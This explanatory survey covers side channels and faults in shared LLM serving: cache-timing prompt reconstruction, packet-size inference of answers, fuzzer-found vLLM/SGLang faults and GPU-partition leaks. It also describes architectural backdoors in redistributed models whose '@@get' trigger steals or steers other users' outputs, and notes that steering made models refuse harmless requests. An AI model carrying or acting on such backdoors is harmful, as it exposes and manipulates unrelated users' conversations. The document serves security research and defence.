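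Timing tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared a cache between unrelated customers. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. In one series of 25 identical requests to OpenAI's embedding model, six took 32 to 39 milliseconds and the other 19 took 76 to 280 milliseconds. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

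The test could miss caching. DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its responses, but its response times showed no measurable difference. The test also became less accurate as the matching text got shorter, and did no better than chance for very short prompts.

The timing also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model has a "decoder-only" design, in which each token is processed without using later tokens. OpenAI had not disclosed this. With any other design, the service could not have reused its work on the start of a prompt when the ending differed.

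Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service.

### From recognising a prompt to reconstructing it

An attacker who can only check whether a complete text matches another user's prompt must already have that text. Reconstructing an unknown prompt becomes feasible if the service reveals whether each additional token matches. For example, a secret of eight words, each one of four known possibilities, has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences. An attacker who can confirm each word before guessing the next needs at most four guesses per word, or 32 in total. With a dictionary of 2,048 words, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible sequences, but the same method needs at most 16,384 guesses.

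In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) recovered an eight-word secret belonging to their own second account through a live relay, a service that forwards customers' requests to model providers. Each response included the number of input tokens that came from the cache, so they did not need to measure time. Only the correct word raised this count by one. The attack needed 32 candidate decisions and, with repeated measurements and controls, 258 requests.

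The researchers chose favourable conditions, in which they knew the roughly 960 words before the secret and had only four candidates for each word. In each of two live runs with eight candidates, the procedure stopped when one response did not use the cache. They estimated that recovering eight words from a 2,048-word dictionary would take 98,370 requests with the same checks. Real attackers may also know the preceding text, since popular coding agents put thousands of tokens of public instructions before each user's request.

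Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct prompts from timing. They could not reliably detect one extra cached token, and one wrong guess makes all later guesses fail. Each guess also enters the cache, so measuring the same guess again may detect the attacker's own text.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, avoided these problems by observing the order in which answers arrived. They targeted SGLang, an open-source engine that at the time, by default, first served the waiting request with the longest match in the cache. Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker knows the first three words. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests "a", "an" and "the" as the next word. The attacker sends the known words followed by each guess, placing these requests between two groups of filler requests that all read "Imagine you are %".

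Once the first fillers have run, every later filler matches four tokens in the cache. The guess "Imagine you are an" also matches four, because the victim's prompt is in the cache, while the wrong guesses match only three. The engine therefore answers the correct guess before the second group of fillers and the wrong guesses after it. The attacker keeps "an" and guesses the next token.

The attacker must know how the engine schedules requests and how the model splits text into tokens, both of which are often public. Some attackers also know the template around the victim's private details, for example because they use the same application. The table shows how much knowing the template helped on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

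| Type of prompt | What the attacker knew | Fully recovered | Guesses per token | Guesses per recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with blanks | Nothing | 56 of 180 | 212 | 4,843 |
| Template with blanks | The template | 170 of 180 | 132 | 3,115 |
| Role for the model to play | Nothing | 120 of 153 | 126 | 1,502 |
| Role for the model to play | The template | 151 of 153 | 68 | 1,234 |
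| Single instruction | Nothing | 899 of 1,000 | 172 | 2,183 |
| Single instruction | The template | 997 of 1,000 | 50 | 948 |

Rare words account for most of these guesses. When the attacker knew part of the prompt, over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In a prompt asking for a diet and exercise plan, an attacker who knew the template recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses.

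These counts leave out the filler requests. The engine ran up to 16 requests at a time, and the attack needs more than 16 fillers both before and after each group of guesses. Sending those 60 guesses one at a time would take over 2,000 fillers. Testing several guesses together takes fewer fillers but wastes guesses.

Wu and colleagues ran the attack on a single GPU with simulated users. It recovered less text with more than about 200 users, because new requests pushed the victim's text out of the cache. On a public cloud, the attacker's requests must also reach a GPU that can use the victim's cache. Later versions of SGLang may not have this weakness, since the version tested in *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) serves requests in order of arrival by default.

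### Which providers separate caches now

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, repeated the audit on three providers in November and December 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that connected to them directly. Fireworks, one of the three, had shared its cache globally a year earlier. These are the most recent results for several services:

| Service | Who can share a cache | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
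| OpenAI | Users in one organisation | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, direct | Users in one workspace, a subdivision of an organisation | August 2026 |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Users in one organisation | August 2026 |
| Google Gemini | No sharing between customers found | August 2026 |
| Groq and Fireworks, direct | No sharing between accounts found | Late 2025 |
| DeepSeek | One user only | Late 2024 |
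| OpenRouter, using its own provider accounts | Different customers, on some models | August 2026 |
| OpenRouter, using the customer's own provider key | No sharing between accounts found | Late 2025 |

Fahey did not retest Deep Infra, Lepton, Perplexity or Replicate, so their current position is less clear.

OpenRouter reintroduces cache sharing between customers because it sends their requests through its own accounts at the providers, which treat them all as one customer. In Fahey's tests, every request to Groq through OpenRouter found the other account's text in the cache, compared with 4.8% of requests to OpenAI. Fahey contacted OpenRouter twice in late 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access. The following year, Sun and colleagues still found sharing between accounts on 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings they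 tested, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic.

A relay cannot easily fix this by opening an account for each customer. OpenAI does not let customers simply buy additional organisations, and Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation. Sun and colleagues found no provider that let a relay attach a customer label to its requests that the provider would enforce. A company that serves many people through one provider account has the same problem, since the provider does not know which users to keep apart.

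### Delays and separate caches

A provider could keep one shared cache and hide hits by delaying each one until it takes as long as a miss. Gu and colleagues pointed out that customers would lose the speedup but the provider would still save GPU time. Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that this does not hide hits on ordinary engines, because the saved time also speeds up the requests waiting behind them.

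Suppose an engine processes up to 2,000 tokens in each step. To test whether a 1,000-token text is in the cache, the attacker sends it, followed by short requests totalling 1,500 tokens. If the text is not cached, the engine has 2,500 tokens to process, and the last short requests finish in the second step. If it is cached, the remaining 1,500 tokens all fit into the first step. Delaying the response to the 1,000-token request does not hide when the short requests finish.

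Sun and Xiao tested this attack on vLLM with recorded production traffic, running one copy of the engine at up to half its capacity. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of giving that answer when it is not. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single test scored at least 0.98 and took between 20 and 176 requests. The attack works only if no other customer's request arrives during a short window, so very busy services are harder targets.

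To cut the attacker's advantage to 0.1 on an idle engine, random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times the time the cache saved. Sun and Xiao also proved that if customers can learn nothing about one another from the cache, they cannot benefit from one another's cached text, although the provider can still save some computing. They recommend a separate cache salt for each group of users who trust one another. This stops reuse between groups, though a software fault could still send one user's text to another.

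Researchers disagree about how much efficiency is lost when users have separate caches. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings, but *CachePrune* (2026) reports that separating users removes most of the efficiency gained from caching. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model.

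The cost of separating users' caches depends on how much of their prompts is the same. People who type their own questions have little text in common, but users of the same coding agent all send the same long instructions first. Sun and colleagues modelled this by placing public agent instructions before 5,713 real chat requests. Fully separate caches raised the cost of tokens to between 2.29 and 3.14 times that of a shared cache. Sharing the public instructions and separating users from the first private token onward raised it by 1.7% to 2.5%.

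That makes partial sharing the better choice for agents if the operator decides in advance which text is public. *CachePrune* and similar systems instead try to identify sensitive text and share the rest, so any private text they miss remains exposed. Sharing public instructions still lets a stranger learn that somebody is using that agent, which matters little if the agent is popular.

### Reading encrypted answers from packet sizes

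A network observer can infer the lengths of tokens in a streamed answer without an account or a shared cache. The service often sends each token in its own encrypted packet, so the packet's size reveals the token's length. In an example from Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, an answer about Portugal began with a 95-byte packet containing "Port" and a 93-byte packet containing "ug". Subtracting the constant 91 bytes of packaging gives token lengths of four and two characters.

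Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to turn such sequences of lengths into sentences. Many sentences fit the same lengths, so they also used earlier sentences and the assistant's typical style. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%. They demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. An answer often repeats or implies the question, so the attack also reveals a good deal about the prompt.

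Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts models, reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied greatly across other answers and models. The attacker also cannot check a reconstruction against the real text. In March 2024, Cloudflare began adding a field of random length to every streamed message to hide the token's length. It did the same for customers who use its gateway to reach other providers.

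Packet sizes and timing can reveal a conversation's topic even when the exact length of each token is hidden. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, each 100 times, mixed with 11,716 questions on other subjects. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart by the sizes and timing of the packets. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a combined measure of precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged). Random guessing would score about 50%.

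An internet provider looking for conversations on one topic would have a harder task because most conversations are about something else. McDonald and Bar Or projected that if there were 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those about money laundering on 17 of the models, with no false alarms.

This projection is based on too few conversations to rule out false alarms. Several models drop to exactly 10.5% precision at 50% recall, the precision that one false alarm among about 2,350 background conversations would produce. One false alarm would also have cut the projected precision at 20% recall from 100% to about 4%. The researchers advise interpreting the projections conservatively, although an observer who watched the same person for weeks could combine many weak signals.

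They tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, the model that was hardest to protect:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

A small drop in this score can greatly reduce precision when the topic is rare. One unpadded model that scored 93.4% had a projected precision of 1.5% at 20% recall, or about 66 false alarms for every correct detection. McDonald and Bar Or therefore consider padding probably sufficient against current techniques. For most other models, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. But padding doesn't affect timing, and some engines generate predictable text faster, so the gaps between packets can still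 reveal something about the content.

The researchers notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with 60,000 recorded conversations. Its classifiers identified which of ten models had produced an answer with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They identified which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent, such as a coding or summarising request, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. When several AI agents worked together, classifiers identified which of ten types of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still detect the type from one agent's traffic.

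These results probably overstate the risk from a commercial service. The researchers hosted the models themselves and used only 60 different prompts, and the classifier always had the full list of possible answers. A real observer would face prompts and models that were not on the list.

Developers can avoid most of this leak by turning off streaming and sending the whole answer at once. The observer would then learn only the answer's approximate length and how long it took. But at 50 tokens per second, the user would wait ten seconds to see any of a 500-token answer, so most services prefer padding.

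## Requests that change or leak other requests in the same batch

Response times and packet sizes reveal information even when the engine works as designed. A fault in the engine can do more damage, because it can let one customer's request change another's answer, delay it indefinitely or crash the server for everyone.

Researchers at the University of Maryland built a tool called GRIEF (Greybox Inference Engine Fuzzer) to search for such faults. It found 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, according to a university news article (Brachfeld, 2026). Developers confirmed ten of them, and four received CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for publicly known security flaws.

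### Testing an engine with overlapping requests

Fuzzing means testing a program with many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. An ordinary fuzzer changes the bytes of one input at a time. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that instead changes a trace, a timed list of events from several clients. In one trace, for example, client A might send a long prompt, client B might send another 5 milliseconds later, and A might then cancel just as client C's request arrives and takes over A's memory. A test that sends one request at a time never creates this situation, because its requests never overlap.

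GRIEF runs a trace against a live server and records response times, failures and KV cache activity. It keeps the traces that cause unusual behaviour and alters them by shifting the timing, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two traces. For example, it can place a trace that fills the cache just before one that puts the cache under pressure.

Wrong answers from a language model are harder to detect than crashes, so GRIEF sends identical prompts under different conditions and checks whether the answers match. If they differ, it replays the requests with the model always choosing the most likely token, finds the first token where the answers diverge, and compares the probabilities. If the replay gives its own token a probability of 41% and the original token 40%, a rounding error could have changed the choice, so GRIEF dismisses the case. If the probabilities are 95% and 0.1%, rounding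 is an unlikely explanation, and GRIEF reports a fault.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine, using a very small model so that the tests ran quickly. Their paper, two months older than the university's article, gives this breakdown:

| Kind of fault | Found | In vLLM | In SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data or failed separation between requests | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
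| One request slowing down others | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or freeze | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ten confirmed faults match the university's count. The faults found add up to 13, although the paper's text gives a total of 15.

The attacker in this study sends only valid requests. They cannot choose whose request shares the batch or what a corrupted answer will contain.

### Wrong answers and a disputed leak

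The best-documented fault is in vLLM's KV cache. According to Zyz3366's bug report, *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* (2026), vLLM can give a new request a cache block that still holds a finished request's data and compute the answer from that data. Another customer's conversation could then influence the answer or appear in it word for word. The fault did not require prefix caching, so a cache salt would not prevent it.

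Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to school mathematics problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside a request designed to trigger the fault. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her own mother. The model gave the correct total, 87, in all ten runs alone. With the trigger request, it answered 63 every time because it left out the friend's 24. In another problem, the model gave a wrong answer, then worked out the right one, and its output became confused because the two contradicted each other.

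Such answers are fluent and correctly formatted, and the server reports no error. Brachfeld notes that users therefore tend to assume the model is hallucinating. A developer who reruns the prompt to investigate a complaint will probably get a correct answer, because the request that caused the problem is no longer in the batch.

The leftover-data explanation is now disputed. The official entry, GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), was labelled "disputed" at its last update in August, and a copy modified on 28 October, OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), still was. The proposed patch did not fix the problem, and an unnamed third party attributes the changed answers to ordinary rounding. The identifier does not settle the dispute, because it came from VulDB, a vulnerability database, rather than from vLLM's developers.

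Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that GPU programs add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier, even if the model always picks the most likely token. Other customers' traffic can affect an answer this way, but none of their data leaks.

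Some of the published evidence fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced the trigger request's text with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed identical to the last bit. That would be expected if only the shape of the batch mattered, but surprising if the victim's answer was computed from the trigger's leftover data. The right and wrong answers about the baby outfits also match word for word until one has "times" and the other "multiplied by", the sort of close choice that rounding could change.

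Ordinary rounding may not be the cause of the corruption, because GRIEF's probability check is meant to discard close choices and a normal neighbouring request did not change the answers. But the paper does not give the probabilities for these examples, and the normal request may have produced a batch with a different shape from the one containing the trigger. vLLM has a setting, described in vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, that makes answers independent of batch size. If the corruption persisted with this setting on, ordinary rounding could not be the cause.

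The evidence that prompts leaked is even weaker. Brachfeld reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. But Zhao and colleagues write that the fault they measured does not behave like a direct leak of text, and none of their printed examples contains another user's words. The prompt may have leaked through one of the other six faults of this kind, whose details the researchers withheld to give the developers time to fix them.

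With the same setting on, operators could check a live server for corruption by sending a known prompt at intervals and comparing the answers, since any difference would point to a fault. The setting is in beta and off by default, and it may slow the engine down.

### Frozen and crashed servers

The evidence for the slowdowns is much clearer. Zhao and colleagues had eight clients send ordinary requests to a vLLM server, which completed 3,618 of them with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. A ninth client then kept sending one type of valid request, one at a time, for 47 minutes. Only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token during that period, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds, and none did for the rest of that time. The server reported no errors, and its speed returned to normal when the ninth client stopped.

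Long requests and a full KV cache can also delay other users, but here the GPU was partly idle. vLLM prepares each GPU step in a loop on the server's CPU. The ninth client's request gave this loop more work per step, and the operating system kept suspending the loop. Every customer's request depends on it, so they all stopped together.

The usual defences therefore do not help. A fairer scheduler cannot run while the loop that contains it is suspended, and a limit on simultaneous requests would not have affected a client that sent only one. The researchers did not publish the request's parameters.

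The reported crash affected SGLang servers that offer several LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise one shared model for different customers. The engine can load only a limited number of adapters at once. When many requests for different adapters arrived together while the KV cache was nearly full, the scheduler's list of active adapters no longer matched the loaded ones. The engine then built a batch that exceeded the adapter limit, and an internal check shut the process down.

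GRIEF found this bug in about two minutes. Replaying its 53-event trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The engine kept processing other requests for a while before the check failed, so the logs showed normal activity right up to the crash, and the cause is hard to find without the recorded trace. According to *SGLang Project (sgl-project) SGLang 0.5.10.post1 Reachable Assertion* (Zyz3366, 2026), the server stays unresponsive until someone restarts it, and a default installation does not require users to log in. OSV's *CVE-2026-10300* lists a fix that the project had not yet accepted.

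vLLM had a similar fault in speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54234*, a certain sequence of valid requests could produce a token number just outside the vocabulary. The engine turned this into −1 and fed it back to the model, which crashed the GPU worker and ended every customer's request. vLLM fixed the fault in version 0.24.0.

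An operator can protect customers from one another's faulty requests by giving each customer a separate copy of the engine, but this loses much of the saving from batching. Running a fuzzer like GRIEF before each upgrade costs far less, but it cannot prove that no faults remain.

### Models that make requests compete

Requests can also affect each other without any fault in the engine, because some models combine data from the whole batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hayes and colleagues and Yona and colleagues showed this in 2024 for certain mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Under one method, expert choice routing, each expert selects its highest-scoring tokens, up to a fixed number.

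Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and a victim's tokens score 0.9 and 0.5. If an attacker's request in the same batch contains a token that scores 0.7, that token takes the second place. The expert no longer processes the victim's 0.5 token, which can change the victim's answer. If the attacker's own answer shows that the 0.7 token got a place, the attacker also learns that at most one of the victim's tokens scored higher. By repeating this with different tokens, the attacker can narrow down the victim's scores and compare them with the scores that guessed words would get.

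The attack works only in the unusual case where the model's experts choose tokens from across the whole batch and the attacker's request shares a batch with the victim's. Each query reveals little, so an attacker would have to share a batch with the same text many times to read a prompt. Küchler and colleagues describe the leak as inefficient. A model in which each token chooses its own experts, with no limit on how many tokens an expert accepts, does not have this weakness.

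### Backdoors in a model's design

Küchler and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, showed that an attacker could deliberately build a much more efficient leak into almost any model. The attacker does this with a backdoor, a hidden function that a secret trigger activates. Most research on machine-learning backdoors concerns the weights, but here the attacker changes the architecture, the list of operations that the model performs.

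This attacker supplies the model and does not need to break into the server. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site where third parties often post copies they have converted to another format. The researchers put their backdoors into files in one such format, ONNX, which stores a model as a graph of operations. Once a company deploys the altered model, the attacker sends it requests like any other customer.

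The backdoor has two parts. The first checks whether a prompt begins with a trigger, such as "@@get", by adding up some of the numbers the model computes for the first few tokens and comparing the sum with a stored value. The second part moves data between positions in the batch. The researchers built three versions:

- "Get" replaces the scores for the attacker's next token with the victim's, so the attacker receives the victim's answer. The victim's own answer does not change.
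- "Set" does the reverse, and the victim receives the answer to the attacker's prompt.
- "Steer" alters the model's internal calculations for the victim, which pushes the answer in a direction the attacker chose in advance.

Get and set always work once the trigger activates them. They do not reveal the victim's question, because the model has already processed the prompt by then. Steering can reveal it by making the model repeat the question before answering. With the best choice of layer, this worked on 88%, 100% and 99% of test prompts for three small language models. The unaltered models repeated the question only 5% to 8% of the time. Steering also made the models refuse harmless requests or threaten to report the user to a security team.

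The get and set backdoors together added 19 operations to a model that had more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary tests would not reveal them because test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. But the attacker cannot choose who shares the batch, so the backdoors are better suited to indiscriminate eavesdropping than to spying on one person. The researchers expect the main danger to come from redistributed copies, since large AI companies review changes to their own models.

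### Proving that requests stay separate

The researchers also built a tool that finds such backdoors without knowing the trigger. It tests for non-interference, the property that each user's output depends only on that user's input. It gives each user in the batch a number and follows those numbers through every operation in the model.

Tracking every user who influenced each value would take too much memory, so the tool records only the lowest and highest user numbers. A value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3), and multiplying it by a weight leaves the label unchanged because weights don't come from any user. Adding a value from user 5 changes the label to (3, 5). If the two numbers differ, at least two users have influenced the value, and no later operation can make the numbers equal. If both numbers in every output's label match the expected user, the tool has proved that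 the model keeps the requests separate.

The proof covers only the model. It assumes that the engine forms batches and manages the KV cache correctly, but GRIEF found faults in both functions. The proof also does not account for timing, and it holds only for the input sizes tested. A backdoor could activate at one particular size, so an operator has to check every size in use. Each check took less than 30 minutes on a server without a GPU.

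In 2025, the researchers scanned 1,680 model files from a Hugging Face collection. They proved that 361 were safe and found 269 that mixed data between requests. The other 1,050 received neither result. A file could drop out at several earlier stages, for example if the tool had no rule for one of the file's operations. About 43% of the files with a result mixed data.

### Rounding that depends on a neighbour's data

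These 269 leaks all came from dynamic quantization, not deliberate backdoors. Dynamic quantization stores numbers in 8 bits to save memory and time, and sets the scale according to the data it receives. The operation responsible took the smallest and largest values from the whole batch instead of from each request.

A common 8-bit method divides the range from zero to the largest value in a batch into 127 steps. If the largest value is 1, each step is about 0.0079, and the method stores one customer's value of 0.30 as 38 steps, or about 0.299. If another customer's request in the same batch contains a value of 10, each step becomes ten times as wide, and the method stores 0.30 as 4 steps, or about 0.315. The error in the first customer's value grows from about 0.3% to 5%. If the other customer's value were 100, the method would store 0.30 as zero. The operation in the scanned models uses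 255 steps between the smallest and largest values, so its steps are finer, but they widen in the same way.

An attacker could learn at most the smallest and largest values at each point where the model rounds, which is much less information than the text of a prompt. Even that would be hard, because changes in batch size also alter the answers slightly. Küchler and colleagues call the leak potentially difficult to exploit. Degrading other users' answers might be easier if an attacker could find an input that produces extreme values inside the model, but the researchers did not test this.

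Developers can close the leak by calculating the scale separately for each request. They can also use sample data to set a fixed scale before deployment, but the model is then less accurate on unusual inputs because values beyond the fixed range are cut off.

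## Spying between partitions of one GPU

Customers who run their own programs on the same GPU can also learn about one another, even when Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) puts them in separate partitions. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) showed that a program in one partition can identify which language model is running in another and estimate roughly how many tokens that model has processed.

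### Two parts that every partition shares

NVIDIA claims that each MIG partition has "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system," according to *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023). *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also says it has mitigated cache attacks when customers combine MIG with its confidential-computing features.

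PAGE404 concerns NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a 72-core CPU to a GPU over a fast link. The GPU can read the CPU's main memory directly, which helps when a KV cache outgrows the GPU's own memory. The GPU reads main memory more slowly than its own, so the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of main memory. When a count reaches 256, the hardware notifies the GPU driver, which copies the frequently read 64-kilobyte page into GPU memory.

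All partitions share the counters and the driver. The GPU has only 256 counters, each covering 2 megabytes of main memory, and MIG does not divide them among partitions. When a program reads a region that has no counter, the hardware reassigns another region's counter, usually the least recently used one, and discards its count. GH200 tenants work in containers, so they all use the host's driver. NVIDIA sells software that gives each tenant a separate driver, but it does not support Arm processors such as the GH200's.

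The researchers tested the counters with two programs in separate partitions. Program A read one page 254 times, two short of the threshold, and paused. Program B then read a number of its own pages, each fewer than 256 times, before A read its page twice more. These last two reads moved the page to GPU memory if A's count was still stored. If B had pushed the count out, counting started again and the page stayed in main memory. Once B had read about 360 to 380 pages, A's page usually stayed in main memory. The researchers got the same result with MIG turned off, so partitioning did not protect the counters.

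B needed more than 256 pages because the counters form eight sets of 32, and a page's physical address determines its set. To push out A's count, B has to fill A's set, but B's pages fall into the sets roughly at random. If each page needed its own counter, 256 random pages would fill A's set about half the time, and 370 would fill it about 99% of the time. B also needs more pages because some of them lie in the same 2-megabyte region and share a counter.

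### Passing messages between partitions

Two cooperating programs can use the counters as a covert channel. The receiver reads a page until its count is just short of the threshold, then waits. The sender either reads enough pages to push out that count, which sends a 1, or does nothing, which sends a 0. The receiver then finishes the count and checks whether the page moved. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate, and 15,500 bits per second with about 5% errors when the programs used two sets at once.

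The researchers worked out the layout of the counters with a modified driver, which a real attacker would not have. The attack itself does not need the modified driver, because an ordinary program can request a 512-megabyte block of contiguous memory, and any such block contains pages for all 256 counters.

The driver provides another channel. It handles each page move in several sequential steps and uses the same queue for page faults. On an idle machine, a program can read its page another 20 to 30 times after reaching the threshold before the move starts. This delay grows when another tenant keeps the driver busy. In tests, the sender lengthened the delay by moving its own pages, transmitting about 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate. Only about half the runs worked, because the sender cannot control exactly how busy the driver is.

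A covert channel requires a program inside the victim's partition that deliberately leaks data, such as a tampered software library. At 8,500 bits per second, that program could send a 256-bit encryption key in 0.03 seconds but would need about 76 days to send 7 gigabytes of model weights.

### What a spy learns without help

A spy can also watch a victim who isn't cooperating. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded the signals that known programs produced, trained classifiers on the recordings, and used the classifiers to identify programs in another partition.

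| Signal | Victim's program | Number of candidates | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | Small numerical programs | 10 | 94% | 10% |
| Driver delay | NVIDIA's sample GPU programs | 25 | 94% | 4% |
| Driver delay | Language models | 20 | 94% | 5% |
| Driver delay | Language models, with training and testing on different machines | 20 | 72% | 5% |
| Driver delay | Standard CPU benchmarks | 25 | 89% | 4% |

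The result for the ten numerical programs applies only to programs that read main memory from the GPU. The researchers had to modify the ten programs to do this, and a model that fits entirely in GPU memory would not affect the counters. The driver's delays reveal more because every GPU program uses the driver. For these delays, 72% is probably the most realistic figure, since an attacker will often have to train the classifier on a different machine from the victim's.

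The CPU result is surprising because those victims did not use the GPU. The researchers attribute it to a lock that the driver needs to read a program's memory map. But they describe threads of one process competing for the lock, which does not explain how another tenant's program causes a delay. The cause may be other operating-system work that the tenants share.

The driver's delays also show when an inference program starts and finishes, which helps reveal the number of tokens because longer answers take longer to generate. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small model, the researchers estimated the number of tokens with an average error of 4.6. This estimate covers input and output together, although the paper's abstract calls it the prompt length. The 20 test prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens each, and the answers had 9 to 128, so the attack mostly measured the length of the answers. Always guessing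 the average total would have been off by about 46 tokens. The attack also assumes that the victim handles one request at a time.

None of these experiments recovered weights or prompt text. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest that a finer attack is possible if the spy's page and the victim's page lie in the same 2-megabyte region. The pages would then share a counter, and the spy could estimate, to within 5%, how often the victim had read its page.

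### NVIDIA's reply

The researchers report that NVIDIA acknowledged their findings but did not consider them a security issue, saying that the leakage was coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connections between chips. The researchers replied that their attacks do not require tenants to share a physical NVLink connection, and that in servers with several GH200 modules, tenants could still delay each other through the driver.

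"Coarse" fairly describes what the spy learned, since identifying a program is far less serious than reading its data. The description is less convincing for the covert channels, which can carry any data a cooperating program sends. In both cases, one partition's activity affected another's, which MIG is supposed to prevent.

The researchers are right that the counters and the driver would leak information about whoever used the link. But all the partitions of a GH200 presumably reach main memory over the same NVLink connection, so NVIDIA may mean that strangers should never share a GH200. The attack has no victims if providers follow that rule, and the researchers did not name a provider that breaks it. Even so, a customer who reads NVIDIA's descriptions of MIG could reasonably expect a partition to be safe next to a stranger's.

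Other work makes it harder to rely on NVIDIA's statement about NVLink. *NVBleed* (Zhang and Marquez, 2025) found that activity on the NVLink connections between separate GPUs leaked between virtual machines on Google Cloud. The attack used this leak to spy on Blender, a 3D graphics program, with scores above 88%. A virtual machine therefore does not necessarily hide NVLink traffic, but the paper does not show that Google puts unrelated customers on linked GPUs.

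### Earlier leaks between GPU programs

Researchers were spying on GPU programs before MIG existed. *Rendered Insecure* (2018) identified websites from the way a browser used GPU memory, with 90% accuracy among 200 sites, according to *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026). *Leaky DNN* (2020) attacked neural networks on a time-sliced GPU. The spy measured delays when the GPU switched between programs and used them to recover details of the network's design, including its layer sizes (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, 2025). Time-slicing is still a target, as in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026).

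*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), published by Trail of Bits, described a much more direct leak. GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear their local memory (a small, fast working area) between programs, so a spy could read what the previous program had left there. On one AMD GPU, the spy collected about 181 megabytes for each question a user asked a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the answer closely. The researchers did not find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs. Apple fixed it in its newer chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination released patches. AMD planned an optional mode that clears the memory and stops programs from running side by side.

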